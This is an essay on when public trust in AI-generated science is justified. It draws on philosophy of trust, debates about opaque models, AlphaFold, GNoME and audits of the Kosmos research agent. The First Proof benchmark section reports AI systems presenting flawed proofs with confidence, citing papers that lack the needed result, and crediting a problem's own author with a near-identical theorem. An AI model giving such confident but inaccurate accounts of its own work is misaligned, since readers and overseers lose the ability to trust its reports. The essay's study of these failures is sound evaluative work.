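# Justified public trust in AI-generated science

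## What makes trust in AI-generated science justified?

AI-generated science consists of scientific conclusions for which an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced an essential part, such as the hypothesis, the experimental design, the analysis or the proof. These conclusions come from universities and from companies that stand to profit if people believe them. Hardly anyone who hears of a result can check it, so patients, voters, journalists and most scientists outside the field have to decide whether to accept it on someone else's word.

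A source is trustworthy on a matter if it is competent, honest and answerable on it, whether or not anyone believes that it is. Trust is justified when a person's reasons for it depend on the source's trustworthiness, so that the trust would weaken if the source became less trustworthy. Cultivated trust comes from presentation, reputation or persuasion, and it would persist even if the source were unreliable. People may not know which kind they have, and polls of how much people trust AI research will count both kinds together.

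Ross King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, applies this difference to institutions. He writes that public trust is justified only where institutions are competent, transparent and accountable, and that better public communication is not enough. In his view, the public should not trust a system that gives persuasive explanations while concealing its interests, uncertainties or failures. King led the work on two of the machines his survey describes and thinks AI is the only feasible way to make science productive enough for this century's problems, so hostility to AI does not explain his conditions. But he states them in a few sentences, without arguing for them. He also claims only that they are necessary, and an institution that meets all three can still publish a mistake.

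### Four classes of system

King sorts scientific AI into four overlapping classes, according to how much of the research the machine carries out. AI scientific assistants, one of these classes, perform particular tasks under close human direction. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It fits this class because people choose the protein and decide what to do with the prediction, although King elsewhere lists predictive models under a separate heading.

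An agentic scientific system plans and carries out multi-step research on a computer. In Co-Scientist, for instance, several software agents generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses, and people do or arrange the laboratory work. A self-driving laboratory runs physical experiments within a fixed domain and uses the results of each round to choose the next. In A-Lab, which works on inorganic materials, robots make a compound, automated instruments examine the product, and an algorithm selects what to try next.

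King reserves the name AI Scientist for a system that integrates the whole research cycle, from forming a hypothesis to revising it in light of an experiment. His example is Adam, a machine he built to study the functions of genes in yeast. Adam represented rival hypotheses in formal logic, selected experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and then updated the probability it assigned to each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, though he is assessing his own work. Developers' labels are a poor guide to these classes. Lu and colleagues (2024) named their program The AI Scientist, and it takes a machine-learning project from idea to finished manuscript, but King classes it as an agentic system.

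The class of a system matters for trust because it affects where errors can enter and whether a person could notice them. A biologist who tests an AlphaFold structure at the bench sees the test happen. In a self-driving laboratory there may be nobody watching, and King points out that a command log recording a transfer of 100 microlitres is weaker evidence than a reading from a balance or flow sensor that confirms it. The class does not settle whether a conclusion counts as AI-generated. One way to judge that is King's standard for giving a machine credit, which is met if the discovery probably would not have happened without the machine's contribution. A program that corrected the spelling would not meet this standard, but an assistant that supplied the one structure on which an argument about a drug depends may well meet it.

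### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Many philosophers would deny that relying on a chair to hold you, or on the weather not to turn suddenly cold, is trust, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work. Trust, according to Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, to which the distinction owes much, also involves depending on another person's good will. Someone we trust can betray us, or at least let us down. Kant's neighbours only relied on him when they used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because he had made no commitment to them.

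Later writers tended to drop the milder half of that phrase, a tendency that *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes. The milder half is more useful for science. If a laboratory promises a check and then forgets to run it, it has let its readers down, but it would be strange to call that betrayal.

In the strict sense of trust, we rely on software but trust the people and institutions that build it, run it and vouch for its output. Some philosophers also speak of trusting machines, in a less demanding sense of the word. The stricter usage has the advantage of making clear that a program cannot be held accountable for an error.

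Most real cases combine reliance on someone's self-interest with trust in their goodwill, as in Baier's example of a shopkeeper after a poisoning scare. Customers may rely on his concern for his profits to make him guard against poisoners. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least so long as this costs him nothing. A company that sells AI-designed drugs has a similar commercial reason to avoid errors that buyers would discover, but this gives much less protection against errors that raise sales and take years to be discovered.

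John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that even scientists cannot avoid trusting others by believing only what they have checked themselves. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported a measurement on short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. The team then split into five groups to search the pictures, and measured some 300,000 interesting events to find the 47 they wanted. One group needed about 60 person-years to analyse a third of the material. Hardwig says many of the authors would not know how a given number in their own article was reached. None could have done the experiment alone, and anyone who tried would have finished long after the result was obsolete.

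Hardwig draws a general structure from cases like this. Suppose that A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Then B's belief can be rational, even if B could not understand A's evidence. B's reasons are unusual because they bear only on whether A has done the necessary work, so they do not strengthen the case for the claim itself. A chain of such beliefs must therefore end with someone who has the evidence. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that AI-generated science makes this requirement harder to meet, because the last link may be a program whose steps nobody can follow and which nobody can hold responsible.

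Hardwig thinks a layperson should usually defer to experts rather than make up her own mind, though some readers may find that too strong. But he allows that she may rationally refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These objections carry more weight from a layperson than from another expert, who can test the argument itself and so has less need to ask who is making it. When a company announces a finding about its own product, questions about money and motive are among the few that an outsider can competently ask.

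In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. She rejects the common view that society needs more trust, because more trust in the untrustworthy would be bad. Placing trust well requires judging particular people for particular tasks. She would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, an AI system's record at predicting protein structures is little evidence of its competence to analyse a clinical trial.

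O'Neill suggests asking whether a person is competent, honest and reliable. Psychologists who study how the public judges experts use the slightly different criteria of expertise, integrity and benevolence. Expertise is knowledge and skill in the subject. Integrity is honesty and keeping to the rules of the field. Benevolence is concern for the people whom the work affects, which is close to Baier's good will. A program might have something like expertise, but readers have to look for integrity and benevolence in the people behind it, who may have one without the other. For example, a firm may report honestly on a profitable drug while neglecting a disease that mainly affects the poor. A reader could then reasonably believe the finding and still doubt that the firm chose its research with the public in mind.

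### Well-placed and misplaced trust and distrust

Trust and distrust can each be well placed or misplaced. A biologist who builds on an AlphaFold 2 structure places her trust well if she trusts it because CASP, a recurring outside assessment, tests prediction methods against structures that are not yet public. A researcher who discards a chatbot's literature review after finding invented references in it places distrust well. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill's example of misplaced trust is the investors, many of them professionals, who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Her example of misplaced distrust is the parents who refused the MMR vaccine, against measles, mumps and rubella, because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than the disease.

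Distrust can cause harm even when it seems cautious. The parents in the vaccine case exposed other people's children to measles as well as their own. The harm from distrust is also harder to see than the harm from fraud. Madoff's victims knew who had defrauded them and how much they had lost, whereas a patient who goes without a sound treatment because her doctor dismissed the evidence may never find out.

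King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people working with an AI system did better on average than people working alone, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was better than the human, human involvement often lowered performance. The results do not show that distrust was the cause, and some of the loss may come from people accepting the AI's bad advice while rejecting its good advice. Still, they are evidence against a policy of blanket suspicion.

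### A test for justified trust

Trust can be well placed without being justified, as when someone believes a sound laboratory only because she likes its logo. Justified trust can also be misplaced. Hardwig concedes that a layperson may take every reasonable care and still be misled by a false claim to expertise. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, make a related point about experiments on how people use AI advice. Counting only correct acceptances does not distinguish a user who accepts a correct answer after examining the evidence from one who accepts it because the interface encourages deference whatever the quality of the answer.

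Whether trust in an AI system is justified depends on whether that trust would fall if the system became less reliable.

Suppose a company announces that its AI system has identified a promising drug compound, and two people believe it. One has read the famous company's well-written press release. The other knows that an outside laboratory repeats a sample of the company's experiments every year and is free to publish whatever it finds. If the company quietly switches to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes, its press releases will be as well written as before, and the first person will remain just as confident. But the laboratory will begin to report failures, and the second person will become less confident once she hears of them. She doesn't need to understand the chemistry, as long as someone can detect the change, is free to report it, and has a way to reach her.

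O'Hara, writing about trust online, argues that the goal should be to create causal links between trust and trustworthiness, not to raise trust unconditionally. In Ferrario's account, as summarised by Karnatak and colleagues, a user's confidence is justified when it comes from a reliable process of assessment, one that tends to bring perceived trustworthiness into line with actual trustworthiness. Some philosophers use "justified" more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes trust that is worth having because some value will come of it. That may be a good reason to trust a friend, but the hope that public confidence would speed up medical research is no reason to believe that a particular drug works.

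The test applies to distrust as well. A person who would remain suspicious of AI-generated results despite any amount of good evidence is no more responsive to trustworthiness than the reader of press releases. However, the test does not determine how much trust is right. Someone's confidence might fall from near certainty to strong belief as a system deteriorates and still be far too high.

The test is difficult to apply because, as O'Neill points out, the untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness to succeed. They will therefore copy any sign of quality that is easy to copy, and fluent explanations are now very easy to produce. Other people's opinions are not a reliable guide either. O'Neill remarks that fifty thousand buyers of a biscuit can be wrong, and she adds elsewhere that information about the public's attitudes mainly helps those who want to influence the public, including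 political parties. Better evidence comes from sources that expose themselves to loss. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without question. A shop that sold bad socks could make the same promise, but keeping it would be expensive.

King's conditions are candidates for the scientific equivalent of that promise. They concern institutions, and in this they differ from the proposal of Karnatak and colleagues, whose conditions concern one user faced with one output. A user at a screen may be able to question the answer and ask for its sources. Most of the public meets AI-generated science at several removes, in a news report or a prescription, and has only the institutions to go by. To competence, transparency and accountability King adds independent evaluation and a visible separation between scientific evidence and institutional advocacy, meaning argument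 for a decision, a product, a policy or the institution itself. His warning about concealed uncertainties and failures supplies one more. That makes six conditions to examine:

- competence at the kind of problem in question
- inspection by outsiders of the system, its data, its records and its failures
- evaluation by people who do not depend on the party they are checking
- a named person or institution that answers for the result
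- honest reporting of uncertainty
- the separation of evidence from advocacy

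## Can a result be trusted if no one can follow how it was reached?

A process is epistemically opaque when its steps are too many or too complex for a person to follow, and many of the AI systems scientists now use are opaque. The developers of a neural network that classifies medical scans can look up every number inside it and still be unable to explain why it labeled one scan healthy and another diseased. Philosophers disagree about whether Hardwig's chain of trust can end with such a system instead of a person.

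### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which she says is widely accepted among philosophers who study how scientists depend on one another. Her argument has four steps:

1. Scientists depend on work that they cannot check. This is acceptable only if they have good grounds to trust the people behind the work, and those people can take responsibility for it.
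2. Scientists now depend in the same way on opaque AI systems, which cannot take responsibility for anything.
3. Nobody, including the developers, understands these systems well enough to answer for them in full.
4. So the accepted account of trust in science does not cover science based on these systems.

In Step 1, researchers have to trust that their colleagues are skilled and that they make acceptable value judgments, such as how many false alarms to allow in order to miss fewer real cases. Scientific communities regulate this trust through training, peer review and records that let another expert check the work later.

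Step 2 alone would cause no trouble, because scientists have always used instruments they do not understand. A biologist who cannot explain her microscope can trust people who can, but under step 3, no one can give that explanation. Step 3 relies on Paul Humphreys's idea of essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to someone who, given the kind of being they are, could never know everything relevant about it. Because that definition is relative to a particular knower and step 3 is about everyone, Boge and his co-author Paul Grünke added a further level, fundamental opacity, for processes that no one can know in full.

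Koskinen's argument applies only where an AI system's output is itself the evidence, as when a classifier sorts a million images and the researchers report the totals. She agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that opacity does no harm when a system only suggests a hypothesis, which scientists then justify by other means. Her argument therefore does not cover a drug that an AI system proposed and that later passed a proper clinical trial. She also calls these systems highly useful and does not say that their results are usually wrong.

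### Three escapes

The simplest reply is to judge the system only by how often it is right, without asking who is responsible. Koskinen grants that many scientists defend their use of AI this way. But she objects that this ignores responsibility, and so abandons the necessary trust view instead of extending it. She is right, but her objection will only trouble readers who already accept step 1.

Perhaps the program could serve as a sort of colleague in the research group. Koskinen thinks this happens in practice when people insist that only humans are agents, and she calls such programs quasi-agents. She contrasts them with the Hubble Space Telescope, which the philosopher Ronald Giere described as part of a large system of people and machines that produces knowledge together, although only the people are responsible. Somebody has the job of understanding each piece of the telescope's equipment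 and making sure it works. If nobody can do that job for an AI system, calling it a quasi-agent does not solve the problem.

The remaining proposal treats a scientist and her AI system as one extended agent, with the scientist answering for both. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this if the human can respond when something goes wrong. As Koskinen says, a scientist would probably notice if a classifier took a seagull for a toaster, but she might miss an equally serious error that was harder to see. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, calls outputs that are incorrect but superficially plausible hallucinations, and says that generative models produce them in uses from protein folding to climate modelling.

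Andy Clark argues that we use our memories without monitoring how they work, and that a tool that has become part of our thinking should need no more supervision. Koskinen replies that researchers are more careful with memory. Historians, for example, do not simply accept recollections as evidence, because they know how memory fails. More generally, the justification of a scientific claim has to be public, so that others can examine it regardless of how someone thought of the claim. An opaque system may provide no such justification.

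### The exchange with Peters

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, disputes step 3. He first points out that much scientific AI uses transparent models, such as linear regressions and decision trees, which often perform about as well as neural networks on well-structured data. This makes the problem smaller, but he accepts that scientists may not be able to replace every opaque model without losing performance.

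Peters's main objection is that "taking responsibility" for a system could require fully understanding how it works inside, or only being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He thinks Koskinen needs the stricter meaning, which he considers untenable. Parents do not fully understand why their three-year-old acts as he does, yet they are responsible for the damage he causes. Researchers' minds are opaque too, even to themselves, so on the stricter meaning no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions. Peters thinks outside policing, such as training, reporting guidelines and attempts to reproduce results, makes scientists trustworthy, and that developers and independent auditors could police AI in much the same way. He also worries that the stricter meaning would give companies an excuse to avoid responsibility for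 their products.

The researcher is a much better example than the child, because parents who pay for a broken window don't give anyone a reason to believe what the child says.

Koskinen made a similar distinction in her reply of May 2024. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, quotes her as saying that developers are morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for tools for which they cannot take informed epistemic responsibility. Taking epistemic responsibility requires someone who can describe, on request, the basis of the classifications and explain the criteria for individual ones. Scientists' minds are also opaque, but she denied that this puts them in the same position, because they can publish everything their colleagues need to judge whether a conclusion is valid. In her view, explainable AI, meaning methods that try to show what drove an opaque system's output, does not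 provide this. It offers rationalizations after the event that nobody can use to check whether the classifications were morally and socially acceptable.

Peters replied with the case of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. She points to the plaques, mentions her training on thousands of scans and adds that her past diagnoses have been highly accurate. If this is enough, he argues, an opaque classifier with the right additions could offer as much. Methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature of the input contributed to an output, so they can reveal undue influence from a patient's sex or race. Developers can then test the explanation by hiding the features it highlights to see whether the classifier gets worse, or by checking whether several methods pick out the same features. He concedes that current methods may have a long way to go, and that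 some uncertainty about what produced the output will remain. But inductive science always carries some risk of error, and demanding full transparency from AI holds it to a higher standard than people. He suggests that trust should come in degrees.

Peters is persuasive against the demand for complete inner transparency, which no human scientist could meet, but less persuasive about public reasons. When the neuroradiologist points to the plaques, she gives her colleagues evidence they can assess for themselves, and it would be good evidence even if she had made the diagnosis on a hunch. A map of the regions that influenced a classifier provides such evidence only if those regions contain something doctors recognize as a sign of the disease. If the classifier relies on a pattern that means nothing to any doctor, the map shows which regions influenced the classifier but gives no reason to think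 its diagnosis is right. Doctors would then have to decide whether its record of accuracy is enough to justify trusting it.

### When reliability is all there is

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) thinks that a result can be trusted even if no one can follow how it was reached, and he offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that relying on an opaque system requires the system to be reliable, but does not require trust in somebody who understands everything it learned. On his account, researchers must have compellingly established the system's reliability by empirical tests for the context in question, and the people who ran those tests must be trustworthy, though they need not know how the system works.

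Work on computer simulations had already produced a fuller theory of how this could justify belief, which Durán and Formanek (2018) call computational reliabilism in *Grounds for trust*. A person's belief in a claim about a simulation's results is justified if they hold it because of the simulation and the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. Durán and Formanek borrow an illustration from Alvin Goldman, whose general theory they adapt. A good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whether or not the drinker knows how the machine works, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is just luck.

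Since nobody can survey every step of a large simulation, the evidence for its reliability has to come from elsewhere. Durán and Formanek name four sources:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly represents the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several models with different structures and see whether they all give the same result, which makes it less likely that the result is an artefact of one of them. One team compared two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people.
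- **A history of successful and unsuccessful uses.**
- **Expert knowledge.** This is a rather weak source by itself, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Each source must itself be reliable. A simulation that depends on random starting positions is worthless if the positions its program generates are not random, even if researchers check everything else carefully. Goldman's theory does not require anyone to justify the method behind a belief, but Durán and Formanek require this when researchers vouch for a method. They therefore need a chain of reliable processes, each supporting the next, and they admit that they cannot say where it ends. Ortmann would presumably answer that in practice it ends with testers who deserve trust, which brings back part of what Koskinen wanted.

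Neural networks make the theory harder to apply. A climate simulation starts from equations that its programmers wrote down, so they can verify the program against them. A network that has learned from examples has no such equations, so trust in it has to rest mostly on validation and its record in past use. That record is itself difficult to measure.

Under the theory, even an excellent record supports only the conclusion that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, all other things being equal. The record cannot show what happens when other things are not equal, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner or a company updates its model, or which differences matter. Koskinen describes an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was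 in the picture. No number of tests on ordinary photographs would have revealed this weakness, and it is still not entirely clear why the patch works. Someone who understood how a classifier reached its answers might have predicted the failure, but people who have only a record have to wait for a failure or go looking for one.

Reliability can still support justified trust, but only if testing continues. If a person trusts a system because it did well three years ago, and the company has since replaced that version, their reason for trusting it no longer applies to the current one.

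### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI system that has a good and recent record. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two policies for deciding what to believe. Under AI preemptionism, the doctor replaces their own reasons with the system's verdict. Under the total evidence view, the doctor adds the verdict to those reasons, possibly giving it a lot of weight.

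The case for replacement depends on track records. An invented example shows how a doctor can do worse by sometimes overruling a more accurate system. On yes-or-no questions, the system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the doctor in 80, and their errors are independent. They disagree in about 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of these and the doctor in 8. If she always follows the system, she gets 90 right. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 85.

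But she need not choose at random. If she could tell which 8 cases the system had got wrong, perhaps because she had information about those patients that it lacked, she would get 98 right. Preemptionism rules out this possibility. Lange adds that AI makes the standard objections to preemptionism worse. Users of a system with an impressive record may assume that its output already takes into account whatever they know. They may also find it hard to notice when the output is misleading, since the system does not hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might. And a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict has no reasons left to help her think further about the case.

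Lange proposes that people defer to a system of proven superiority unless one of four conditions holds: the question is outside the domain in which the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. This is sensible, but it is closer to preemptionism than the name "total evidence" suggests, because when none of the conditions holds, the user defers and her own reasons seem to make no difference. The last condition is also difficult to apply to an opaque system, because it is hard to know what the system has considered. Lange accepts that few current systems would easily qualify for this much deference. He thinks some medical imaging programs come close, if they have been rigorously validated in clinical settings and doctors can question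 odd results.

### The AlphaFold trilemma

AlphaFold is the best case for relying on a track record, and it also shows that such reliance can commit us to using results we have neither tested nor explained. By 2024 it had predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, whereas scientists had determined about 170,000 by 2020, mainly by experiment. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (Zakharova, 2025) says that most scientists who use the predictions take them at face value. In drug discovery, for example, researchers may use a predicted structure to generate candidate molecules and then test the most promising ones in the laboratory, without testing the structure itself. Nobody knows a general principle that explains how proteins fold, and AlphaFold has not revealed one.

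Zakharova argues that we cannot accept all three of the following claims, although each is plausible:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has confirmed is not scientific knowledge unless it can be derived from theories, laws or mechanisms that are.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human has it or has any way of getting it.

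In favour of claim 1, scientists have good reason to treat the predictions as authoritative, and they build on them as they do on other knowledge. For claim 2, she contrasts the return of Halley's comet in 2061, which scientists know about because they have a theory of the comet's motion, with the forecasts of an imaginary guru who is good at predicting which discoveries will deserve a Nobel Prize. We would not call his forecasts scientific knowledge. Knowing how often AlphaFold is right doesn't help either, because a person who knows the odds of a lottery still does not know that her ticket will lose. Another imaginary case gives claim 3 its appeal. If a black box fell out of the sky and nobody could open it, it would be absurd to count its contents as scientific knowledge.

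Traditional empiricists may want to reject claim 1, but Zakharova rejects claim 3. She draws on Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a whole and depends on its function there, so no individual needs to have it in mind. AlphaFold may have found a principle of protein folding that nobody can decode, and on her view that principle could be part of scientific knowledge.

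That is hard to accept, because the only evidence that AlphaFold has found such a principle is that its predictions are good. A reliabilist can instead reject claim 2, which is easier to defend. The lottery comparison is weaker than it seems, because a lottery's odds are the same for every ticket, whereas AlphaFold's answer depends on the amino acid sequence of the particular protein. Zakharova objects that standard validation cannot establish reliability for proteins whose structures are unknown. The CASP assessments partly answer this objection by using unpublished structures, but the problem of changed conditions remains. They can use only proteins whose structures somebody has managed to determine, and the rest may differ in ways that affect AlphaFold's reliability.

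Patients are safer than the trilemma might suggest. If a predicted structure is wrong, the molecules based on it will probably fail in the laboratory or in a trial, and if a drug succeeds there, its justification doesn't depend on the structure. Song (2026) makes the related point that AlphaFold's predictions are reliable because of how they are connected to other scientific work and to scientific communities. The risk is greater when nobody tests the result later.

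### Knowledge without understanding

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) grant much of this but think something is missing. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. People would be right to use its vaccine, but nobody could say why it worked or continue the research if the oracle went away. Against Ortmann, they argue that reliability may suffice for knowledge, but that science also aims at understanding. Depending on an output that no human understands differs from depending on a human expert, because we can question the expert and somebody in the community still understands the matter.

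They say a community understands a claim when it can explain the claim, challenge it and, if necessary, reject it, and when it keeps the skills to do so without depending on one AI system. They therefore separate verified findings, which have passed a check that the community accepts, from understood findings, which people can also explain, defend and contest. Researchers who report an AI-found result should state which kind it is. They do not want useful results held back until people understand them. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and they could use an AI-found treatment that succeeds in clinical trials in the same way.

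A lack of understanding is not in itself a reason to disbelieve a verified result. Heidari and Mohseni still give a practical reason to care about understanding. An accurate system may not stay accurate in new domains, and people who understand the subject can check it without relying on the system itself. Some of these checks need only testing, since a good trial can show that a drug has stopped working even if nobody knows why it worked. But people have to decide which trials to run, and without understanding they will often not know where to look for failures.

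### What each side must give up

Anyone who agrees with Koskinen that someone must understand a system to answer for it must stop treating the outputs of opaque systems as evidence in their own right. Those outputs would include most of the protein structures in AlphaFold's database, unless someone confirms them independently. Peters accepts step 1 of Koskinen's argument but rejects step 3, so he must accept that a developer can answer for a verdict she cannot fully explain. Ortmann rejects step 1 for tools and requires trustworthy people only to test them. Anyone who says that AlphaFold produces knowledge must give up either the demand for a known principle behind each prediction or, like Zakharova, the belief that some human must be able to grasp scientific knowledge.

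Full understanding seems the best demand to drop, since human scientists never met it either. But a person who drops it can rely only on the tests, and must be ready to withdraw her trust when the system or its use changes and nobody has tested it again.

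## How can an AI research system show that it is competent?

Anyone who relies on test results to judge an opaque system needs tests that measure how often it is right, which a list of its discoveries does not do. A company can announce ten sound findings whether its system produced twelve findings or ten thousand. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know how many attempts the system made, how the problems and the announced results were chosen, and how often and in what ways the system went wrong.

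### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a system tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5% are true. Its experiments have 80% power, meaning they detect 80% of the true hypotheses, and a 5% false-positive rate, meaning 5% of the false ones pass by chance. On average the system will report 40 true findings and 47.5 false ones, so only 46% of its findings are right, even though every experiment met a common scientific standard. This is mainly because so few of the hypotheses were true. If half of them had been true, the same experiments would have given 400 true findings and 25 false ones, and 94% would have been right. AI makes it easier to test unlikely hypotheses, so this problem may get worse unless the systems are also good at choosing what to test.

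If another laboratory repeated every reported finding with fresh data and the same error rates, about 32 of the true findings and 2.4 of the false ones would pass again, raising the share of passing findings that are true to 93%. This assumes that the repeat's errors are independent of the original ones. If half of the false findings came from a flaw that the repeat shares, such as a bug in software that both laboratories use, those findings would all pass again, and the share would reach only 56%.

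Further repeats with the same flaw lower the share of confirmed findings that are true. One more reduces it to 52%, because it misses some of the true findings and lets all the flawed ones through. One more without the flaw would instead raise it to 95%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of a real system's hypotheses are true, but the example illustrates why "three teams confirmed it" means little until we know how the teams' methods differed.

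### The crystals that DeepMind predicted

The calculation also requires agreement on what counts as a success. In November 2023, Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* that their system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. They released the about 380,000 they considered most stable. "Stable" here means that, according to a calculation, the compound should not break down into any known combination of other substances.

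The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of these structures in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many looked like minor variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements so scarce that it was hard to imagine a use for the compounds. DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in its paper, and that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted materials.

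DeepMind's reply answers only part of the criticism. If other laboratories have made hundreds of the crystals, GNoME can evidently predict compounds that exist. But hundreds is a tiny fraction of 380,000, and the fact that chemists made a compound without DeepMind's help is poor evidence that DeepMind discovered it. Cheetham and Seshadri judged novelty and usefulness by expert opinion, and other chemists might judge differently. The count of 380,000 is a fair measure of how many structures passed DeepMind's calculation, but not of how many new materials there are.

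### Problems fixed in advance

Mathematics provides a clearer test of competence, because experts usually agree on whether a proof is right. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems ten problems from current research whose solutions nobody has published. The number of problems is public from the start.

The first round, in February 2026, was informal: participants ran their own systems, and the organizers did not grade the answers. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, publicly available systems had confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI thought at least six attempts by its own unreleased models were probably correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of them.

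*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter design for the second round, which ran from March to June 2026. Each problem came with a human proof of at most eight pages. The organizers first tried the problems on several leading models and kept ten that none of the models had solved. They then ran four systems themselves, giving each system one attempt per problem, 24 hours in total and no human help. Thirty experts refereed the solutions, which were labelled with random animal names so that the experts would not know which system had written which.

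The systems returned 39 solutions instead of 40 because one of them lost an answer to a technical fault. Seventeen passed, meaning the editors judged them essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. ProofCouncil, built mainly by researchers at ETH Zurich, produced six of these. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) produced five each, and Princeton's system produced one.

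On seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems passed, so a headline could have said that AI solved 70% of them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this is not the score of any one system. Someone who ran all four would still have had to work out which answers to believe.

The organizers' choice of problems also limits what we can conclude from the scores. They kept problems that other models had failed, so five out of ten may understate how often ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solves research problems in general. On the other hand, every problem had a short proof that somebody had already found, whereas mathematicians working on an open question do not know whether a short proof exists.

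The kinds of error a system makes are at least as informative as its error rate. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems often worked through routine steps in detail and then rushed past the hardest one, sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain the result they needed. On one geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro credited an earlier paper by the problem's own author with a theorem that was practically the problem itself, and deduced the answer from it. On another problem, its solution relied on a result holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, a mistake that a non-expert would have struggled to find. A reader who checked only a few easy steps of such a proof would have been reassured, so an expert has to read the hard part unless software can check every step. Some other failed solutions did much less harm because they were marked as incomplete.

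In the third round, in October 2026, the organizers began to score a wrong answer lower than no answer. The best results improved considerably. First Proof (2026) credits ProofCouncil with nine correct solutions and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with seven. Humanize, which ran on an open-weight model that anyone can download, got none right. Since the problems and the scoring had both changed, the gains are only a rough measure of progress.

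Anthropic's entry, Siege, solved three of the ten problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that it declined to answer five, so it was right on three of the five it answered. Someone deciding whether to give Siege a problem would want the first figure, while someone looking at a proof it has already submitted would want the second. Five answers are too few to estimate the second figure with any confidence.

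### Audits of research agents

Most research has no answer key, so evaluators check the individual claims in a system's reports. Edison Scientific's Kosmos system spends up to 12 hours searching the literature and analysing a dataset, then writes reports that cite a source or a piece of code for each statement. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to do their own analysis or find their own support in the literature.

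They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, including 85.5% of those from data analysis and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation. Unfortunately, a journalist would be most likely to repeat an interpretation, such as "this protein protects the heart", rather than a statement about data, such as "this protein is more abundant in the hearts of these patients".

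The company ran this audit and describes the three reports as representative without showing that they are. The percentages imply that the experts saw only 19 interpretive statements, of which 11 were accurate. With so few, the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), two researchers outside the company, checked Kosmos in a different way in *When AI Does Science*. They took three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology and tested whether genes picked at random from the same data would have done just as well.

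- Kosmos had proposed that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation through p53, a protein that helps to protect them from damage. Only four cell lines had complete data, and about three quarters of random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. The auditors rejected the hypothesis.
- A 12-gene score for predicting the return of prostate cancer beat about 98% of random scores at ranking patients by risk. But the size of the effect was unremarkable, and the auditors called the result uncertain.
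- Kosmos had also named two genes as predictors of how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. One, OGT, did no better than chance. The other, CDO1, did very well: only 0.39% of random genes matched it. The auditors considered this a well-supported discovery.

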